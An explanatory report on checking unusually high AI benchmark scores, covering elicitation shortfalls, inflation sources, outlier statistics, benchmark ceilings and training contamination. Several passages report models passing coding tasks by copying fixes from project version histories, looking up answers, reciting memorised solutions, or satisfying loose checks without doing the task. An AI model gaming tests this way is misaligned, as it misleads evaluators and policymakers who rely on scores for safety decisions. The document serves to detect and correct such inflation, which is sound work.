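# Validating an unusually high AI capability score before it becomes the reference

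## Why the highest score tends to become the reference, and how it can be wrong

A capability score is meant to measure what an AI model can do. It is the share of a test's tasks that the model passes, or a figure computed from that share. AI companies publish such scores when they release a model, and government institutes, nonprofits and university groups often run the same test on the same model and publish their own. An evaluator is any organisation or team that runs a test and publishes the score, and evaluators' scores often differ. Readers then need a reference score to judge the others against, and they tend to pick the highest.

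The usual argument for using the highest score as the reference is that a poorly run test can hide a model's ability but can't create it. This holds only if nothing besides ability has raised the score. If something else has, the other evaluators' results are judged against the most mistaken one.

A single benchmark result can affect AI funding and research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two examples. In 1987, a US defence agency's speech benchmark showed that the best AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification test, started the deep learning boom.

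### From one task to a score

The simplest tests compare a model's answers with an answer key. In an agent test, the model uses tools to work through each task over many steps. SWE-bench is a widely used agent test for programming. The model gets a real bug report or change request from an open-source project and has to write a patch (a change to the code). The project's own test suite then grades the patch (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

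Suppose the task is to fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password blank, an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The harness, the software that runs the test, starts an isolated copy of the project's code and supplies a prompt that describes the bug and gives any rules. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, the prompts, tools and control loop that let it act as an agent. The model writes some reasoning and a request to open the login file, and the scaffold opens the file and returns its contents. The model then proposes an edit, the scaffold makes it, and the model requests a test run, which returns an error message. The loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Such loops range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis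 is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Throughout, the harness keeps a transcript, the full record of the attempt.

The grader then determines whether the attempt passes. Here it might be two unit tests (small programs that each check one behaviour). One tries an empty password, the other tries no password value at all, and the site has to refuse both. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that human reviewers filtered for quality, a patch passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. Careful test makers also keep a reference solution, an answer they believe is correct, and confirm that it passes the grader. For work with no single right answer, the grader is often a second language model following a rubric.

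The result is recorded only as pass or fail. A fix copied from the project's version history, an example from Kirgis and colleagues, therefore counts the same as one that came from understanding the bug. The difference is visible in the transcript but not in the score.

The score adds up these pass-or-fail results over all the tasks, but evaluators can combine them in different ways because models behave differently from one attempt to the next. If a model succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task, it will pass three times in a row about 42% of the time and at least once in three about 98% of the time. All three figures are correct, but if two evaluators report different ones, their results will seem to disagree even when the model performed equally well for both.

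### The case for the maximum

Suppose evaluators A, B and C give the same model the same test and count results the same way. They report scores of 60, 63 and 82.

Real disagreements can be large too. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, measured about 55% (plus or minus 3) for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of hard science questions where the developer had reported 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish theirs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the possible causes. Changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test depending on which programming interface was used. Some companies that host open models returned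 errors or cut answers short. Engineers at Anthropic have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, though they haven't measured the effect.

The main argument for taking the highest score as the reference is that most of these faults push scores down. Elicitation is the effort (prompts, tools, time, attempts) that an evaluator puts into getting a model to show its full ability, and weak elicitation can hide much of that ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *The Elicitation Game* points out that the missing ability sometimes turns up long after release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own capability evaluation as a lower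 bound because somebody else may get more out of the same model.

The other half of the argument is that no prompt can give a model an ability it lacks. If the model passed 82% of the tasks for C, then it can pass 82% of them, and A and B simply failed to bring that out. One version of this reasoning is already a written rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, and where a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI keeps the highest, in order to capture the upper end of what the model can do. (That rule is about settings such as thinking effort. It doesn't tell anyone how to choose between rival evaluators, but the logic carries over easily.)

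This second premise is fine for ordinary prompts but becomes less reliable as the elicitation effort grows. The AI Security Institute's list of elicitation techniques includes internet access, which helps a model show what it can do but also lets it look up the answers if they are online. The evaluators who try hardest not to underestimate a model's ability may therefore be the most at risk of overestimating it.

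*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) compares the two mistakes to a student who knows the material but fails from nerves and a student who doesn't know it but passes by cheating. The argument for using the highest score as the reference accounts for the first mistake but holds only if the second doesn't occur.

### An error model

It helps to write both mistakes into one line, with everything in points:

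**observed score = true ability − elicitation shortfall + inflation + chance**

True ability is the score the model would get by doing the tasks as intended if the evaluator elicited it fully. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties full elicitation to the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that there is no clear stopping point, because there is always some further way to improve a model's result. To compare A, B and C, it is enough to hold all three to the same level of effort.

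The elicitation shortfall is the capability that the evaluator failed to bring out. For convenience, it also includes correct work that the grader wrongly rejects, and this part can be large. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks in a test of airline customer-service agents and found errors or ambiguities in 25. Removing those 25 raised the average share of tasks that 13 models passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

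Inflation is the part of a score that doesn't come from the ability under test. Chance, the luck of a particular run, gives a score near 60 a standard deviation of at most about 2.2 points on a test of 500 tasks with one independent attempt at each. Luck could easily explain the 3-point gap between A and B, but not the 19-point gap between B and C.

Suppose first that inflation is zero and chance is small enough to ignore. Every observed score is then the true ability minus some shortfall. All of them are too low, the highest is the least too low, and adding a fourth or fifth evaluator can only help. "Take the maximum" is exactly the right rule. (Chance spoils this slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. With three equally good evaluators and the 2.2 points above, the bias is a bit under 2 points.)

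Allow inflation, and the same rule selects whichever evaluator has the largest surplus of inflation and luck over shortfall. An extra evaluator is now also an extra opportunity for somebody to make a large upward error, and one such error is enough. The three scores can't show which situation holds. Here are three invented histories, leaving chance out, that all produce 60, 63 and 82:

| What happened | True ability | A | B | C |
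|---|---|---|---|---|
| C elicited far better than A and B | 85 | 85 − 25 = 60 | 85 − 22 = 63 | 85 − 3 = 82 |
| C's set-up contains an error worth 18 points | 65 | 65 − 5 = 60 | 65 − 2 = 63 | 65 − 1 + 18 = 82 |
| The same error, and the model also saw test items in training | 50 | 50 − 5 + 15 = 60 | 50 − 2 + 15 = 63 | 50 − 1 + 15 + 18 = 82 |

In the first history, C is 3 points off and the others are far off. In the second, C is 17 points off and B is nearly right. In the third, none of the scores is close, and A, with the lowest score and the worst elicitation, comes nearest by accident. Going with the majority doesn't help either. A and B agree in all three histories, and in the first they agree because both elicited badly, as could happen if two evaluators used the same weak scaffold.

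### Where inflation comes from, and whom it affects

Inflated scores have four main sources. Training contamination means that test items or their answers were in the training data, so the model can recall what it should have to work out. A faulty grader may pass wrong answers, either because its checks are too loose or because the model has found a way to satisfy them without doing the task. Answer leakage means that the model gets access to the answer during the run, through files, tools, the web or the scaffold. The evaluator can also make a procedural mistake, such as leaving failed attempts out of the count.

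The inflation can be small. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched their own transcripts for successes due to cheating and found shares of at least 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on the test and the kind of cheating. With inflation of that size, the highest score would still usually be a decent guide. But always choosing the highest score also means choosing the rare one that is inflated by 18 points.

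When comparing evaluators' scores, it matters whether an error is shared or local. A shared error raises every evaluator's score by a similar amount. Training contamination is usually shared, because A, B and C all test the same model, which has memorised the same material. A local error is in one evaluator's set-up and raises only that evaluator's score. For example, a mistake in C's harness raises C's score to 82 without changing A's or B's.

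The other two sources of error, loose checks and answers the model can find, can affect all three scores or only C's. Loose checks in the test suite that the test's makers distribute raise all three scores, but if they come from a judging model that C swapped in, only C's score rises. Similarly, an answer in the task files that everybody downloads can raise all three, while an answer on the web can raise only C's if only C gave the model web access. Disagreement between evaluators is therefore a clue to local errors, but agreement is no evidence against shared ones.

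### Once 82 is the reference

Suppose a developer's policy calls for extra safeguards when a model scores 75 on this test. The model is below that line on B's figure and well above it on C's. Real policies do use such measurements. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) lists decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, among the uses of accurate measurement. Proposals for slowing AI development may use them too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based on pretraining loss (roughly, how badly a raw model predicts text) "and other measurements". If those included test scores, an inflated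 reference would trigger a limit too early.

For dangerous capabilities, a false alarm may well do less harm than a missed danger. That is a fair reason to act on 82 for now, but not to believe it or to mark A and B down for not reaching it. Overestimates also do harm. OpenAI notes that flawed evaluations misrepresent the safety case for a model and can misdirect research.

Forecasts also change quickly in response to high scores. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median guess was that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks a model could complete half the time would be ones that take humans 24 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that a new estimate of about 12 hours for one model already made her forecasts look much too conservative. METR, the evaluator where she works, gave that estimate a range of 5.3 to 66 hours,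 and she didn't take the figure literally. Nothing suggests the estimate was inflated, but an inflated one would have reached forecasters in the same way. Its effect could also last, because analysts often draw trends through the best score at each date, as in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and a falsely high score stays on such a line until a later model beats it.

A's and B's gaps of 22 and 19 points now count as their own failures of elicitation, and their natural response is to keep adjusting until the gaps close. Epoch describes evaluators of open models similarly experimenting at length to replicate known scores. This is good discipline if C was right, but if C's harness has a fault, the quickest way for A and B to reach 82 is to adopt that harness along with its fault. All three would then report about 82, removing the disagreement that might have exposed the error.

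## Which high scores call for investigation

Suppose five evaluators test the same model, and each has a 10% chance of making a serious local error that inflates its score. The chance that at least one score is inflated is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the error adds 18 points, like the one in C's harness, and error-free scores differ by only a few points, an inflated score will almost always be the highest. A reader who picks the highest score therefore has about a 41% chance of getting an inflated one, compared with 10% for a reader who picks at random. With ten evaluators, the 41% would rise to 65%.

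The median is much less vulnerable to such an error. At least three of the five would have to make one to inflate it, and the chance of that is under 1%. The median still isn't a good reference, because an ordinary evaluator doesn't elicit the model's full capability, and the median includes that shortfall. But the highest score needs more checking than the others simply because it's the highest.

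Decision analysts call a milder form of this problem the optimizer's curse, the name Smith and Winkler gave it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). People who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate will on average get less than they estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces one of their examples, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

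Evaluators of one model are in much the same position, since they are all measuring the same ability. With five of them and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, luck alone puts the highest score about 2.6 points too high on average. If each evaluator also has a 10% chance of an 18-point error, the average excess rises to about 9 points, compared with 1.8 for an evaluator chosen at random. (Both figures leave out elicitation shortfalls.)

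The curse gets weaker as the true differences between the options grow. Smith and Winkler replaced some figures in a 2007 correction because of an error in their simulation, but this finding did not change. The same should hold for evaluators. If C's elicitation is known to be much better than everyone else's, C's score is probably the highest for that reason and deserves less suspicion.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that a similar paper from a year later also used a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the estimates as a group help to determine how far each one moves. Such adjustments work well for small, frequent errors, but a harness fault is rare and large. Either 18 points should come off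 C's score or none should, so taking off 9 would be wrong in both cases. It makes more sense to estimate the probability that the fault exists.

### How much suspicion a jump deserves

Twyman's law is a rule of thumb among data analysts that a figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. If a website's user count doubles overnight, a broken counter is more likely than a real doubling of the audience. Real changes that large do happen, but errors that large are usually more common.

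Bayes' rule gives the probability that a score with a jump as large as C's is seriously inflated. Suppose that 10% of scores like C's are seriously inflated, and that a jump this large appears in 30% of inflated scores but only 2% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 scores, 100 are inflated, and 30 of those show the jump. The other 900 are sound, and 18 of those show it. So 30 of the 48 scores with the jump, or 62.5%, are inflated.

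The inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Share of scores inflated, before seeing the jump | Chance of inflation if 2% of sound scores jump this far | Chance of inflation if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 3% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 20% | 79% | 43% |
| 30% | 87% | 56% |

In the middle column, inflation becomes the more likely explanation once the starting share passes 6.25%. The starting share should be C's own 10% rather than the 41% from the five-evaluator example. That 41% is the chance that the highest score is inflated, before anyone sees how far it is above the others. Starting from 41% and then adding the evidence of the jump would count some of the same suspicion twice.

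Nobody has a good estimate of the starting share. It should be higher for a harness that nobody outside the evaluator has examined, or for a test with known faults. Such tests are common enough to make 1% hard to defend. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on eight reviews of benchmarks by Epoch AI. One benchmark came out as verified and three as flawed, and the other four didn't supply enough information for a verdict. (A flawed benchmark can also push scores down, so this isn't a rate of inflation.)

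An investigation can be worthwhile even when the chance of inflation is below 50%. If the harm from a false reference would be 20 times the cost of an audit, the audit is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 5%.

### Why outlier tests help so little

The 2% figure stands for how often a sound score lies this far from the others. It would be convenient to get that from the scores themselves, and statisticians have a standard tool for judging a single suspect value, Grubbs' test. Chemists use it on very similar data. CIPAC's *Appendix V Grubbs Table*, a guide for pesticide analysis, applies it to the average results from different laboratories. For a suspiciously high value, NIST, the US standards institute, defines the test statistic as

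**G = (highest value − mean) / standard deviation**

where the mean and the standard deviation come from the same small set of values. If G is greater than a critical value, the highest value counts as an outlier.

The scores 60, 63 and 82 have a mean of 68.3 and a standard deviation of 11.9, so the Grubbs statistic, G, is 1.146. LibreTexts' *Critical Values for Grubb's Test* lists 1.155 as the 5% critical value for three results. Because G is below that value, the test does not identify C's 82 as an outlier, even though it is 19 points above the next-highest score.

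With only three results, Grubbs' test could hardly have found an outlier. Its statistic, G, is the extreme value's distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, and a more extreme value increases both. GraphPad, which makes statistics software, points out that G can't exceed 1.155 with three values. The general limit is (N − 1)/√N, which is 2/√3 for three results. NIST's formula for the critical value multiplies this limit by a factor slightly below 1, and with three results the factor is so close to 1 that the critical value almost equals the maximum.

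A one-sided test, which looks only for high outliers, flags them slightly more readily, with a critical value of 1.1531. But with three results, it still mostly measures how closely the lower two agree. If A scores 60 and B scores 63, C would need about 111 out of 100 to count as an outlier. If the scores are 61.0, 61.1 and 63.0, the test would flag 63.0, although luck easily explains a gap of 2 points.

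Adding evaluators makes an outlier easier to detect. If a fourth evaluator reports a score of 62, G is 1.489, just over the 5% critical value of 1.481 but below the critical value of 1.496 at the 1% level, which CIPAC recommends. If a fifth then reports 61, C's score is an outlier at both levels. The test shows that C's score differs from the others but can't establish that it is the one in error.

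It is more useful to know how far apart sound scores have been in other cases. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provides some data in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. SWE-Bench Pro is a programming test from the company Scale AI, designed as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS ran five models through it with the same plain scaffold, which gave them only a command line, and compared the results with the developers' own:

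| Model | CAIS, plain scaffold | CAIS, OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |

Two of the five developer scores were 15 or 16 points above CAIS's first result. Both gaps shrank to less than 4 points when CAIS switched to Codex, the scaffold OpenAI makes for its own models. Better elicitation is the most likely reason, because CAIS had already blocked the ways it knew of for a model to find the existing fix. Suspecting inflation because the original gaps exceeded the 2% figure would therefore probably have been a mistake. For Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator's score was higher than the developer's.

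Five models on one test are too few to give a reliable rate, but the results suggest that 2% is much too low when the evaluators use different scaffolds, and even 10% may be. A rate that low makes more sense when C's scaffold, tools and limits are close to A's and B's and the 19-point gap remains. The easiest first step for A or B is therefore to run C's scaffold in their own harness with the known routes to the answers closed, as CAIS did. If their scores rise to near 82, C probably elicited the model's capabilities better. If they don't, the next step is to check C's harness or grading.

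### A score above the ceiling

Another check doesn't require a second evaluator. If a test marks correct solutions wrong on some tasks, a model that solves every task properly will score below 100%. A score higher than that model would get needs an explanation.

SWE-Bench Pro is the best-documented case. Its public part has 731 tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), then audited it later that year and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best reported pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

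OpenAI first ran an automated filter on each task's instructions, grading tests and model attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then had those reviewed in two separate ways.

In the first review, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task. They could run the tests, examine failed attempts and check whether nearby code clarified ambiguous instructions. After several independent investigations, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.

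In the second, five experienced software engineers examined each task. OpenAI had trained them on the benchmark's goals and the types of fault to look for. They judged each task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before seeing any of the automated analysis, and sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

It would be a mistake to subtract all of these from 100%. The vendor Hyrax (2026) does roughly that when it gives the test a ceiling of about 70%. OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, and three of them can make correct work fail: tests that insist on details the instructions never mentioned, instructions that leave out requirements, and instructions that point the model in the wrong direction. The remaining kind is low coverage, meaning tests that check too little of what the task asked for. Low coverage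 lets incomplete work pass, so it raises pass rates and doesn't lower the ceiling. OpenAI doesn't calculate a ceiling, but its figures are enough for an estimate:

| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tasks where low coverage was the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Tasks that may reject correct work | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Estimated ceiling | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The two reviews differ on how many tasks were broken but give nearly the same ceiling, around 75%, because most of the extra tasks the engineers objected to had weak tests. The reported score of 80.3% is above that ceiling.

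A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks. Only 551 to 561 tasks are outside the faulty group, so even a model that passed all of them must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that may reject correct work. A model that passed nine in ten of the tasks outside the group would need to pass about half of the faulty ones to reach the same score.

This is a good reason to look at the transcripts, but it isn't proof of inflation, because a test that may reject correct work can still accept some of it. If a test requires a particular class name, a model that happens to choose that name will pass, and a strong model may be good at guessing what a project's maintainers would have called something. In a comment on the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader who had audited the whole benchmark said such tasks measure whether a model can read the maintainers' minds or has memorised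 what they wrote. Lucky or well-informed guessing is a kind of ability, though not quite the intended one, whereas memorising is training contamination.

The ceiling is also uncertain. The same reader judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%, and 80.3% is well inside that range. An auditor can mistake a very hard task for a broken one, which would make the estimated ceiling too low. OpenAI's estimate could also be too high, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. And an evaluator may have repaired some tests before running them, in which case the ceiling for the original version doesn't apply.

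The check is more informative when applied to individual tasks than to the total. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Anthropic's Claude, describes one in which the project's code had treated "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of". The maintainers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, which expect the wrong behaviour, so a model that does the task correctly will fail it. A pass on this task is much stranger than a pass on one whose tests require a particular class name, and an auditor with limited time should read that transcript first.

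At least one score above the ceiling was badly inflated. The software company Cursor measured 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. According to Hyrax, when Cursor reran the test with the projects' version histories sealed and internet access restricted, the score fell to 73.0%, slightly below the estimated ceiling. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from those histories.

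### When real jumps are common

A surprisingly high score may be correct, because AI has been improving quickly. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of November 11, 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 5 points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI had measured a rise of 14 points a year in the best score since September 2024, so a 5-point improvement is about four months of progress in one release. An evaluator who dismissed every result above the trend would have dismissed a real advance.

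The objection is right about the trend. If large improvements are common, more of the sound scores will show them, and the right-hand column of the first table applies instead of the middle one. With a 10% starting share of inflated scores, the chance that a score showing a large improvement is inflated falls from 62.5% to 25%. Anyone who still uses the rate of large improvements from a slower year will raise too many false alarms.

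Faster progress does little to explain a gap between evaluators, though. A, B and C all tested the same model, and if that model is much better than its predecessors, all three scores should go up. Faster progress could widen the gap only if newer models depended more on a good scaffold. CAIS's results don't support that, since the difference between the Codex and plain scaffolds was about 25 points for GPT-5 and about 4 for the newer GPT-5.4.

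A jump is also easier to believe when it shows up on more than one test. METR compares a surprising result with the model's other scores as well as with the trend. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro to Claude Fable 5 and gives 58.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro. On Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with 90% ranges that overlap almost completely. A lead of nearly 22 points on one test and less than 1 on the index is worth a closer look.

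One innocent explanation is that Anthropic's models may be especially good at programming. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the later Claude Fable 5.1 an overall index score of 164 but 167 for software engineering, while GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and 164 for software engineering. So the fairest comparison for a surprising programming score is with other programming tests that don't share its tasks or harness. Poor results on a very different kind of work are weak evidence against such a score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of the index. This shows a limit on what the index can predict, but it isn't evidence that anybody inflated it.

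Fast progress doesn't explain a score above the ceiling either. A stronger model will pass more of the sound tasks, but the faulty ones will still reject correct work, so legitimate scores should cluster just below the ceiling as models improve. A score in the eighties on SWE-Bench Pro therefore needs an explanation, however good the model is.

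## Test items in the training data

Test items often get into training data by accident, because many public tests reuse material that was already online. For example, the original fixes for SWE-bench's tasks are public, and AI companies collect training text from the same open-source projects.

### How the items get in

The simplest case is an exact copy of the test, with answers that the model can later recall. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained models of several sizes on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. Even a single copy lowered the models' prediction error below the minimum that the researchers had estimated for clean data.

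Developers can find exact copies of test items by searching the training data for matching text, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that this search misses other forms. A rephrased question has the same answer as the original, so it may help the model nearly as much. A public discussion of a solution, such as a forum thread or a project's release notes, may give only a hint, like which file to change or what the maintainers called a new option. Such hints help most when the task's instructions omit those details.

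Synthetic data is harder to judge. Developers often have a language model write practice questions, sometimes based on a benchmark, and a model trained on them learns what the test's questions look like and which methods tend to solve them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) shows that Olmo 3's public training data includes material that works like samples from major reasoning tests. "Shallow generalization" is the paper's term for gains that come from practising on typical benchmark problems and don't extend beyond that benchmark. People also learn by practising, so not all of the gain is inflation. The inflated part is the gain that disappears on equally hard problems of a slightly different kind.

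*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how rephrased test questions got into the training data of Soofi S, a model from a German research consortium. The team wanted to include rephrased practice questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, has no training set, but the site that hosts it labels its only set of questions "train", so the team's software also included those. The model therefore trained on rephrased versions of the real test questions, in English and German, including those in the 198-question subset GPQA Diamond.

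Over that stage of training, the score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the test questions appeared. Other scores improved by similar amounts, including an 18.3-point gain on HumanEval, a programming test. Outsiders found the problem in July 2026 by reading the training data, which the consortium had published, though most developers keep theirs private. It's still unclear how much of the 11.1-point gain came from the test questions, because measuring that would take a second training run without them.

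The team withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the model's results on test data it had kept back. The team now searches its training data for word sequences from its tests, though this can miss rephrased questions. Its other fix, a list of which parts of each data set are meant for training, is probably more useful.

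### Why evaluators agree on the wrong score

Training contamination usually inflates a model's score for every evaluator, so anyone who ran Soofi S on GPQA Diamond would have got the inflated score. *BenchChecker* (2026) provides some evidence from programming that changing the scaffold makes little difference to the inflation. It removed contaminated tasks from Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark related to SWE-bench, and rescored the top ten entries on the leaderboard. The entries lost up to 55.9% of their scores, but the losses differed by at most 3.3% between entries that used the same model in different scaffolds.

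Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with those from its own runs, found that most matched closely and took this as a sign that systematic overestimation is rare. The match is good evidence against errors in a developer's own evaluation, such as a miscount or a faulty grader. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same public questions, so a model that had memorised some of the answers would have scored too high in both evaluations.

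Contamination can still make one evaluator's score stand out if the evaluators use different items. Suppose A and B test the model on private items, or on items written after its training ended, while C uses the old public set. C's 82 could then come from memorized answers even if C's harness and grading are faultless. A and B should check that all three used the same items before they look for a fault in C's set-up.

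Stopping a model from looking up answers during the run doesn't stop it from recalling answers it saw in training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revises SWE-Bench Pro by repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks and adding a locked protocol against lookups. But the public fixes are older than the models, so the models may have memorised them. For the same reason, the 73.0% that Cursor measured after sealing the projects' version histories may still partly reflect memorised fixes.

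### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered both faulty and memorised tasks. To check for faults, engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every reported fault. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks were flawed. The tests required a particular way of writing the fix in 35.5% of the 138, and checked for functions that the description never mentioned in 18.8%. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks still make up about 16% of all 500. That puts the ceiling near 84%, yet Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June.

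A model can pass a flawed task by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and placed it in about the right version of Django.

Counting the passes that depend on details missing from the instructions takes little effort, because the evaluator already has the results. But a model can sometimes guess such a detail, and the count leaves out memorised passes on tasks with complete instructions. The true inflation could therefore be smaller or larger than the 31 tasks, which are 6.2% of the benchmark.

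OpenAI also tested recall directly. It used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task description, the reference solution and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judging model rated how much task-specific information each reply added. Where the evidence of recall looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

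All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, including the line numbers, from a task's ID alone.

A model that can recite a fix has seen it, but it may not have relied on that memory during the test. A model that can't recite anything may still benefit from a rephrased copy or a partly remembered hint. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recite or how many points memory had added, so its audit shows that contamination exists but doesn't measure its effect on scores. The audit was still enough for OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The same probing on SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

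### Other tests for memory

On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), filling it in correctly is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model can't work out the exact wording of a wrong option from the question alone. The paper includes the caveat that some lists of options follow a pattern. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, a model may well guess 30.

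Evaluators can also compare the suspect test with similar material from elsewhere. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models gave the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on outside material. The gap looks like memorization, but *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) offers other explanations. One is that reviewers picked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified partly for their clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess.

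A model can't have memorised a question written after its training data ended, so a sharp drop on newer items suggests that memory helped with the older ones, although the newer items may simply be harder. A test made up entirely of new items rules out memorised questions. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after the training cut-off of Claude Mythos Preview, so memory of the problems can't explain that model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's test (97.6% to 42.3%). However, the Olympiad has only six problems, and a new problem can closely resemble an old one.

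If dates don't help, evaluators can write new items to match the old ones. The best-known example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of problems modelled on GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The method works only if the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to confirm. Once the new items are public, they can end up in training data too.

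Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about charts from scientific papers, in its training data, despite filters for the images. To check whether memorization had raised scores, staff altered 100 items so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that memorization probably contributed little. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but with 100 items and a score near 86%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so an effect of a few points could go unnoticed. Anthropic left out the score for MMMU-Pro, another image test, because it found many of the images in its training data and couldn't easily write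 enough equivalent questions.

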